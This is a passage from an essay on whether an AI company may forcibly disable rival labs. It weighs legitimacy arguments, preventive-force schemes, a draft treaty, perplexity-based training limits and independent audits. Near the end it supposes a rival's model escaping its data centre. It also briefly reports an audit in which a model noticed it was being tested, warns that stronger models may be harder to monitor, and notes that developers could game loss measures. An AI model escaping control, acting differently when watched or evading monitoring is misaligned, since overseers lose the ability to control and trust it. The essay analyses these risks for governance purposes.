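
A judge whose decisions nobody can appeal may decide every case wisely, but the people who lose will often think she is wrong, and they have no safe way to find out. If there is an appeal court, someone who thinks the judge is a fool can check whether the court has ever overturned her, and can ask it to overturn her decision in their own case.

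People can check a government in much the same way, by asking whether it has ever lost an election and left office, whether it obeys courts that rule against it, and whether newspapers can publish evidence of its crimes. C's directors can answer these questions about A's country without believing in liberal democracy. The answers will sometimes count against A's country, since many democracies have ignored a court or punished a journalist.

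C's directors may accept the facts but deny that they matter. They could say that a government should be judged by whether it makes people safer and richer. They and A would then disagree about whether the criterion is relevant, which is harder to resolve than a disagreement about who meets it. But C's side may already have partly conceded that the criterion is relevant. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wants internet governance to be "multilateral, democratic, and transparent", and Sun wants developing countries to have a greater voice. Anyone who demands a say in rules that affect their country has some reason to accept that people should have a say in rules that affect them. The ministry could answer that its claim was about states and doesn't extend to individuals.

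A's executive has another problem, because her government is accountable mainly to its own voters. They may remove it for raising taxes but re-elect it after it mistreats foreigners. C's citizens can't vote in either country. Free elections therefore strengthen the government's authority at home but don't give it authority over people abroad.

Accountability can also disappear even in a democracy. Amodei worries that an army of automated drones could obey illegal orders that human soldiers would refuse. The argument about dictators who no longer need human enforcers therefore applies to elected leaders too. He suggests giving courts or a legal panel an "off switch" and banning fully autonomous weapons from domestic use.

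The technology that makes C's state more dangerous would also remove one of the best reasons for trusting A, which is that its executive needs other people's cooperation. If she ordered an attack today, her engineers could refuse, resign or tell a reporter. If AI agents could carry out the whole operation, she would need far fewer people to agree with her.

### From a democratic country to a company

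A's executive has to assume that A can act for its country to get from "democracies must lead" to "A may stop the others". But a democratic country can have authority that its companies lack. For example, its parliament may tax people, which a bakery may not do. Voters chose the legislators who set the taxes, but they did not choose A, its directors or its plan, and most have probably never heard of the plan.

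The argument also fails to distinguish A from B. If B is in the same country, it has the same voters, courts and newspapers. A democratic home country would therefore give A and B the same warrant against C but no warrant against each other, so it would not justify A's original plan to stop everyone.

Amodei rejects the assumption in general terms. He fears that AI will become too capable for either governments or companies to control safely without checks, and cites the East India Company as a company that took on the role of a state. It had its own army and, from 1765, collected taxes in Bengal. It had a royal charter, and Britain's Parliament later passed laws to regulate it, but the people of Bengal had no vote in the company or in Parliament. A would begin with less authority than the East India Company, since nobody has given A a charter to govern anyone.

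Anthropic tries to limit its leaders' power through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. If A had a trust like that, outsiders would have somewhat more reason to believe its executives could not do whatever they liked. But B's staff and C's citizens would have no part in choosing the trustees.

A's government may also disagree with A about what the country needs. PBS News reports that in June the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its most powerful models, citing national security, and that the restrictions were later lifted. That request came from officials who answer to an elected president. A company that attacked C on its own initiative would be making foreign policy for voters who had never authorized it and who would suffer if C's state retaliated.

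C may have a better claim than A in one respect, because its government may have ordered it to act. In some countries, states and companies are very closely tied. The Congressional Research Service says that China's five-year plan guides corporate strategy and is meant to give the Communist Party a larger role in Chinese firms. If an official mandate were enough for a warrant, C would have a warrant that A lacks.

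C's mandate still gives A and B little reason to accept its authority. A government can authorize its own laboratory to speak and act for it, but it can't create a duty for people in other countries to obey. The mandate is also weak evidence of what C's own citizens want if they had no real chance to reject the government. It identifies who is responsible for C's attack, but it doesn't make the attack legitimate.

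### Which differences matter to the warrant?

Some differences between A and C bear on who should have power over others: whether courts can stop a developer, whether anyone can remove its leaders, and whether its home state threatens its neighbours or brutalizes its people. C's directors can investigate these differences even if they dislike what they find. But most of them are differences between countries, so they support a government's case for export controls or self-defence more than A's case for a break-in.

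Other differences only reflect which side A is on. A's executive may say that her company believes in freedom, that C's culture is too obedient, or that the future will be better if it follows her country's ideals. She may be right, but C's directors can say similar things about harmony and order, and her claims give nobody who starts on their side a reason to switch.

A company leader may cite both her company's values and its democratic home country. She can find out which reason she is relying on by imagining that her country abolishes elections tomorrow while the company's staff, models and ideals stay the same. If she would still claim the right to stop everyone else, her claim never depended on democracy. If she would give it up, she thinks that nobody should hold such power without being accountable for it, and she has to explain which voters can remove her now.

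## Which enforcement plans could pass the test?

Suppose an impartial examiner shows that Company A is better than Company B or Laboratory C at judging which models are dangerous, and B and C accept the result. A's chief executive no longer has to assume anything her rivals deny, but she still has to explain why the best judge of models should decide which models other people may train.

### Being correct and being the boss

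The American philosopher David Estlund thinks this step is a common mistake. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), his reply to an expert who claims a right to rule is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at making them, but he denies that this gives those people authority over everyone else.

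If a jury acquits a guilty man, a neighbour who saw the crime knows the verdict is wrong, but she may not imprison him herself. The jury's verdict binds people even when it is wrong. Estlund argues that nobody has authority over others without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept, which roughly means every reasonable one. A trial can meet this standard because people with very different outlooks can accept it as a fair procedure that tends to reach the truth.

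A's executive could reply that B and C have already accepted that A is the better judge. Estlund considers a similar argument for giving educated people more votes. Education may improve people's judgment, but educated people may also share some other trait that makes it worse in ways nobody has measured. The examiner may likewise have missed something that makes A's judgment worse. A hundred accurate verdicts on ordinary models are little evidence of how A would judge a rival about to overtake it.

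Immanuel Kant's objection applies even if A has no hidden bias. In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he argues that people without public laws and courts would be insecure even if all of them were good. Each would have a right to do what seemed right to her, without deferring to anyone else's opinion. If two of them disagreed about who owned a field, neither could create a duty for the other just by deciding the matter, because that would subject one free person to another's choice. Only a common will can bind everybody, which in practice requires public institutions, and A is just one private party among several, however good it is.

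Kant thought people could force one another to leave the lawless condition and live under common laws, so A might say it would attack only to bring B and C under common rules. But if A and B are in the same country, they already have common laws. Kant also denied that states could force each other into a shared state, and recommended a voluntary league instead.

Kant gives more support to A's government. He thought that when states share no common law, a neighbour's preparations for war, or even a menacing growth in its power, could give a state the right to go to war. But C's government would have the same right against A's country, and Kant wanted states to leave this lawless condition because it was so dangerous.

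### Would B do better by obeying A?

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is more promising for A. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that one person normally has authority over another if the second would do better by following the first's directives than by relying on her own judgment. "Better" means by the reasons that already apply to her. For example, a hiker who wants to avoid poisonous mushrooms will do better by following an expert's advice than by guessing.

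B already has a reason not to release a model that kills people. If A judges 90% of models correctly and B judges 80% correctly, B can halve its mistakes by following A. This argument doesn't require consent or good character, so A seems to have authority over B on this subject.

But B could instead follow a majority vote among all three companies. If C is also right 80% of the time and the three err independently, the vote is right 92.8% of the time, so both A and B would do better by following it than by following A. On these figures, Raz's theory supports a panel with power over all three companies. If A were right 95% of the time, however, the panel would be right 94.4% of the time, and B would do slightly better by following A.

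Raz also recognizes that for some decisions, such as whom to marry, deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. Whether to release a lethal model is not one of these decisions, so this condition does little to protect B. C's government could more plausibly argue that the condition protects a nation's control over its own laws.

Stephen Darwall objects that Raz's condition is not enough for authority. A financial expert may know how someone should save for retirement, but that doesn't entitle the expert to give her orders or hold her to account for ignoring them. If Darwall is right, A's accuracy gives B a reason to listen to A, but it doesn't create a duty to A.

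Even if Raz is right, his theory would not justify the original break-in. An authority guides people by telling them what to do, and A's engineers told B nothing before they entered the data centre. At most, A had a right to order B to stop, which may not include a right to enforce the order by wrecking B's machines.

### What a plan would need

A plan that answered all these objections would have four features:

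1. Its conditions name no one.
2. Someone other than the claimant decides whether the conditions hold.
3. Its limits also bind the claimant.
4. Someone can review the action afterwards and make the claimant pay for a mistake.

If the conditions don't name companies, B and C can see how to avoid enforcement or qualify as enforcers. An independent judge addresses Kant's objection to one private party deciding for another. Limits on the claimant keep A from stopping everyone's training but its own. Review and liability give B the protection that courts give people when somebody claims to have acted in self-defence.

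These features can give B a reason to accept a decision it thinks is wrong, but they don't make a plan wise. An international panel could fairly apply a limit that was far too high to prevent a catastrophe, or so low that it stopped harmless medical research.

### Preventive force with a penalty for error

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane designed a plan of this kind for governments. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), they reject a complete ban on attacking threats that are not yet imminent, because waiting can lead to many deaths, but they also oppose letting each state decide for itself.

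Under their proposal, a state that wanted to attack would first present its evidence to an international body. After an attack, an impartial commission would investigate whether the threat had been real. If the threat was not real, the attacking state would face penalties, such as paying compensation. If it was real, states that had opposed the attack might have to share its cost. Both sides would therefore have something to lose by misjudging the danger.

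The United States had invaded Iraq the year before, citing weapons of mass destruction, but American-led inspectors later found no stockpiles. Under Buchanan and Keohane's scheme, a commission would have used that finding to begin a case for compensation.

A commission on AI would have a harder job. Inspectors can look for a warehouse of chemical weapons, but the commission couldn't observe what B's model would have done if A had let the training run finish. It could study the partly trained model in isolation, but only if A had not destroyed it. A fair enforcement plan would therefore pause a suspicious run and preserve the files instead of wiping the machines.

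If a veto blocks the UN Security Council, one of Buchanan and Keohane's options is to let a coalition of democracies authorize the attack, subject to the same investigation afterwards. C's government would object that its opponents had appointed themselves as judges. The investigation reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because C's government might have no part in choosing the investigators either.

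### A treaty on superintelligence

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would allow force against dangerous AI projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would restrict training runs based on how many calculations they use, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

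Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Under favourable assumptions, a hidden set of 16 would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure a data centre's power use, and rerun declared workloads to check whether the operator had described them honestly.

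If all this fails, Article XII allows a member state with credible evidence that somebody is developing superintelligence to take "protective actions", which can include cyber-sabotage and military strikes. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and other measures such as sanctions should normally come first.

The limits do not name any company or country, and they would bind the two countries that are ahead. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. A would also have to obey the limits. It could offer evidence about B or C, but only states would have the power to strike. The treaty would not cover an attack by A on its own initiative.

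The plan does less well on having an independent judge. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues openly choose these two for their power, and expect that other countries with leverage over AI may join later. Although the limits on training don't name any country, the initial membership of the Council does. If the United States or China attacked a laboratory in a third country, the Council could hardly condemn the attack unless the attacker agreed.

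A country that refused to join could also face export bans, sanctions and, under Article XII, an attack. The United States and China can't speak for everyone in Kant's sense, even as the two strongest governments. Their agreement is still a safeguard, because they rarely want the same thing, and a limit that both accept is less likely to serve one company's interests. Giving other states seats on the Council and a real right of appeal would bring the plan closer to passing the test.

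Scher and colleagues admit that governments lack the political will to adopt the agreement now. They also warn that better methods of building AI could make its limits less effective, so the agreement would also restrict some research.

### Promises that companies make about themselves

The OpenAI Charter, published in 2018, contains almost the opposite of A's plan. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It suggested that this would typically happen once the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

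The promise names no rival and places the burden on the company that makes it. A, B and C could all make it without gaining any right over one another. But OpenAI would decide which projects counted as value-aligned, so the clause might never apply if its leaders distrust every competitor. Outsiders can't enforce the promise either. And if every developer kept it, the leader would have helpers instead of rivals, which would remove one of the pressures that might keep it honest.

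Anthropic tried a different kind of restraint in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave. The constitution instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone, explicitly including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is widely recognized as fair, whether the power remains subject to meaningful checks, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

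A covert attack on every rival would do badly on all three. If A adopted the same rule and its model followed it reliably, A's executive could not use that model to carry out the attack. That would provide some of the protection that human engineers provide when they refuse an order. The conditions would also apply to B, C, and a government that A's executive liked.

The weakness is that Anthropic writes the constitution, trains the model on it and can change it. The version published in January also covers only Anthropic's general-access models and allows for specialized models that don't fully fit it. B can't rely on a model's refusal if A could retrain the model to comply. Outside testing of A's most capable internal models would help, as would a rule that A must publish any change to the constitution before using it.

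### A common limit with a disputed yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits that would apply to every leading developer, including itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards.

Models process text in pieces called tokens, which are often shorter than a word. For a passage of *N* tokens, the logarithm of perplexity is

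log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

where each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this number the loss, and a lower one means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would score 0.69, which corresponds to a perplexity of 2.

OpenAI published its scores for the first time. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the latest models score below 0.8. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's prediction that further transformative abilities will appear at about 0.68 to 0.70. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives scores of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model.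 Another improvement of the same size would bring OpenAI to 0.703, so it may be close to that range.

Pachocki proposed that developers promise not to pass a first limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. One possible milestone was a successor to today's practice of reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman supported limits that would loosen as safety methods improved. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. This risk is also a problem for A, whose plan begins with a very powerful AI that A trusts.

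Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if a company broke it. OpenAI had proposed a limit that singled out no company and would bind OpenAI itself, but it had not yet proposed a judge or a penalty.

### How the same number can favour one company

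Davidmanheim noticed a problem on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Each token then contains less information and is easier to predict, which lowers the average score.

Suppose A's and B's models each have a total prediction loss of 100 units on the same passage. A's model divides the passage into 160 tokens, so its average loss per token is 0.625. B's model divides it into 125 tokens, so its average is 0.80. A limit of 0.70 would stop A and let B continue, although their models predict the passage equally well.

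OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. In this example it is, since one can divide by characters instead of tokens. Davidmanheim's complaint was that the company disadvantaged by a convenient measure has to explain why fairness requires a change, while the other company doesn't.

Differences in data are harder to fix. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company measures loss on its own text. A shared limit would require measuring loss on the same passage, one that no developer had trained on, and someone trustworthy would have to keep it secret.

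Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He praised Pachocki for publishing the data, released Anthropic's own curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and behave as assistants. 机器之心 gives Kaplan's figures for several OpenAI models, using Anthropic's version of a capability index that combines many tests:

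| Model | Loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic all had a loss of 0.279, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

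Kaplan also objects that developers could easily game the measure. A company could change the last part of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the test text's format differ from what the model had learned. Its loss would look worse, while the finished product might be just as good. Customers don't pay for low loss, so this would cost the company almost nothing. To get a worse capability score, however, it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result, and an auditor would have a better chance of catching the lie.

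A commenter on Davidmanheim's post made much the same complaint. Davidmanheim agreed that a company could deliberately spoil its score on a given dataset, but thought most other plausible measures would be even easier to game. Stronger auditing would help with either kind of measure.

Kaplan also worries that companies that could not improve pretraining might use heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which could reward bad behaviour whenever the training tasks contained a mistake. In Anthropic's automated audit, its four newest models scored 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for misaligned behaviour, with the larger models doing better. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested. He concedes that models with better pretraining can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to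 monitor. Anthropic also raised the risk that companies could use the delay to find better training methods, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

### Whom the yardstick would favour

OpenAI's history shows how much the effect of a cap on pretraining can depend on timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar scores on this measure. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from work done after pretraining, so a cap would hardly have slowed the company down. OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly since then, and a cap would now restrict the company much more.

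OpenAI proposed to limit something at which it was making rapid progress, which counts against a simple accusation of self-interest. Anthropic's alternative doesn't obviously favour Anthropic either. Kaplan wants to add a capability score, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. On Anthropic's index, its best unreleased model scores 186.3 and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4, so a cap between those scores would stop Anthropic first. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

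Limits on computing power raise the same difficulty, because a company with efficient methods can stay below a limit that a less efficient rival exceeds, even if the company's model is more capable. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the main Californian and New York laws on advanced AI. It has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models under the rules. The draft treaty's limit of 10^24 would cover still more, but it would also favour developers with better algorithms.

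In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would limit the computing power that companies spend on making AI more capable. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities, and that reasonable experts would apply in the same way. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest and hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research, so they accept a more complicated definition that leaves out some safety research.

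Companies can apply the reciprocity test to the measure as well as to the limit. A and B could each say whether they would still accept the measure if the other company had the lower score, the more efficient method or the larger safety team.

### Who checks the limit?

Even with a fair measure, an enforcement plan needs an auditor whom rivals can trust. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds some detail to Amodei's plan for outside evaluators. The evaluators would come from several organizations, report incidents and track measures such as the share of research done by AI.

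Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that this would not be enough to reassure a competitor or a foreign government, since the laboratories hire the evaluators and define the danger levels themselves. They compare a slowdown to a stag hunt, which succeeds only if no hunter leaves to catch a hare. As in the game between A and B, each participant does best to hold back if the others do, so a credible witness can keep the group together without forcing anyone. Landemore and Tang would like a citizens' assembly, independent of laboratories and governments, to play a part.

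Secrecy can limit what a rival can check, as a recent audit of Anthropic shows. The evaluation group METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at the company. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is sensible in a race, but it means B has to trust METR's summary. An auditor chosen by both A and B, with a duty to report any breach, would reduce the problem without publishing either company's methods.

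Auditors can also miss things, so a limit needs some remedy for harm. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for damage they cause through carelessness, even if they comply with new safety laws. A similar rule for enforcement would let B recover its losses if A stopped it using careless or misleading evidence.

### Four plans side by side

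The table compares A's original plan with three alternatives.

| Plan | Names no one | Independent judge | Binds A | Review and liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secretly disables its rivals | Only in how A words it | No | No | Only if somebody finds out and a court can reach A |
| A pauses its own work | Not needed | Not needed | Yes | Not needed |
| All accept a limit with outside auditors | Yes, though the measure may favour some | Yes, if A cannot choose or silence the auditors | Yes | If the agreement or the law provides it |
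| States enforce a treaty | Yes for the limits, no for the first judges | Partly | Yes | Weak against the strongest states |

A's pause passes easily because it gives A no power over anyone, but it also does nothing to stop B. A shared limit restrains B only if B agrees to it or is legally required to follow it. The treaty could restrain even an unwilling C, but it is harder to show that its judges are fair. In general, plans need more justification the more power they give to stop people who object.

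A and B might begin by agreeing to the shared limit voluntarily, and their government could later make it law for companies in their country. Governments could then negotiate a version that also covered C. Each step would give somebody more power, so each would also need a more independent judge.

### What if there is no time?

All the alternatives except A's own pause take time to arrange. Suppose A's staff discover late one night that B's model is escaping from its data centre. Nobody at B answers the phone, the regulator is closed, and A can stop the escape within an hour. A's executive proposes to act now and submit to judgment afterwards.

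An example from Estlund seems to support her. After a plane crash, a flight attendant orders an uninjured passenger to help the wounded. The passenger never agreed to obey the attendant, but Estlund argues that refusing would be wrong and so wouldn't free him from the attendant's authority. Perhaps B would be equally wrong to refuse A.

The flight attendant's claim easily passes the reciprocity test. A crew member from a rival airline could give the same order, and the passenger should still help. He can see the wreckage and the wounded, and the attendant's authority lasts only until the ambulances arrive. A's order to shut down B's model is very similar if B's staff can also see the model escaping. In a more typical case, though, A says there is an emergency while B sees an ordinary training run.

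In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a violent storm, and the ship damaged the dock. The Supreme Court of Minnesota thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the ship's owner pay for the damage. A could offer B similar terms by stopping only the escaping model, preserving the evidence, telling B and the authorities at once, and paying for any harm.

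Suppose B makes the same offer and shuts down one of A's models. A's executive would be furious, but she could sue. A court in their country could examine the evidence, order B to restore A's machines, and award damages. Acting first and submitting to judgment afterwards could therefore pass the test between A and B, at least for a brief, reversible action in a real emergency.

A promise to accept a court's judgment fails the test when C's directors make it after C's agents shut down A's data centre. A's executive doesn't trust a court controlled by C's government, and C's directors won't appear before one in her country. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and it can't send police to collect damages. She would consider the promise worthless, and C would have the same reason to reject a similar promise from her. The two sides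 would need something like Buchanan and Keohane's commission, and they would need to agree on it before the emergency.

Requiring payment afterwards would also deter some attackers better than others. Suppose A would have to pay B $1 billion for a mistaken attack but would gain $2 billion in sales while B was offline. A would profit even if it lost in court. A rule could remove that incentive by making A surrender the gain and stop its own training for as long as B was stopped. But an executive who expects extinction will accept almost any fine, so the rule would do little to prevent honest mistakes like those of the five alarmed developers.

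The promise would also mean little after a successful pivotal act, because A might then be too powerful for any court to restrain. The promise is therefore least useful for a pivotal act, the plan with the most at stake.

A's executive may object that this leaves the world defenceless when no court or treaty is ready. If B's model really is escaping, she may well be permitted to stop it, just as the passer-by may break the window. That permission wouldn't let her stop every project that might become dangerous later, and it wouldn't oblige C to leave its machines switched off.

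Institutions can act quickly if people prepare them in advance. Firefighters may break down a door without consulting the owner because the law already specifies who may do it and when. Scher and colleagues would let inspectors require chips to stay switched off if nobody could verify their use, and they suggest remote controls that would let the Council disable the chips. People have discussed the argument for forcible shutdown since at least 2022. A company that spent those years preparing a secret attack, and never asked for such controls, would be partly to blame for having no time to consult anyone else.
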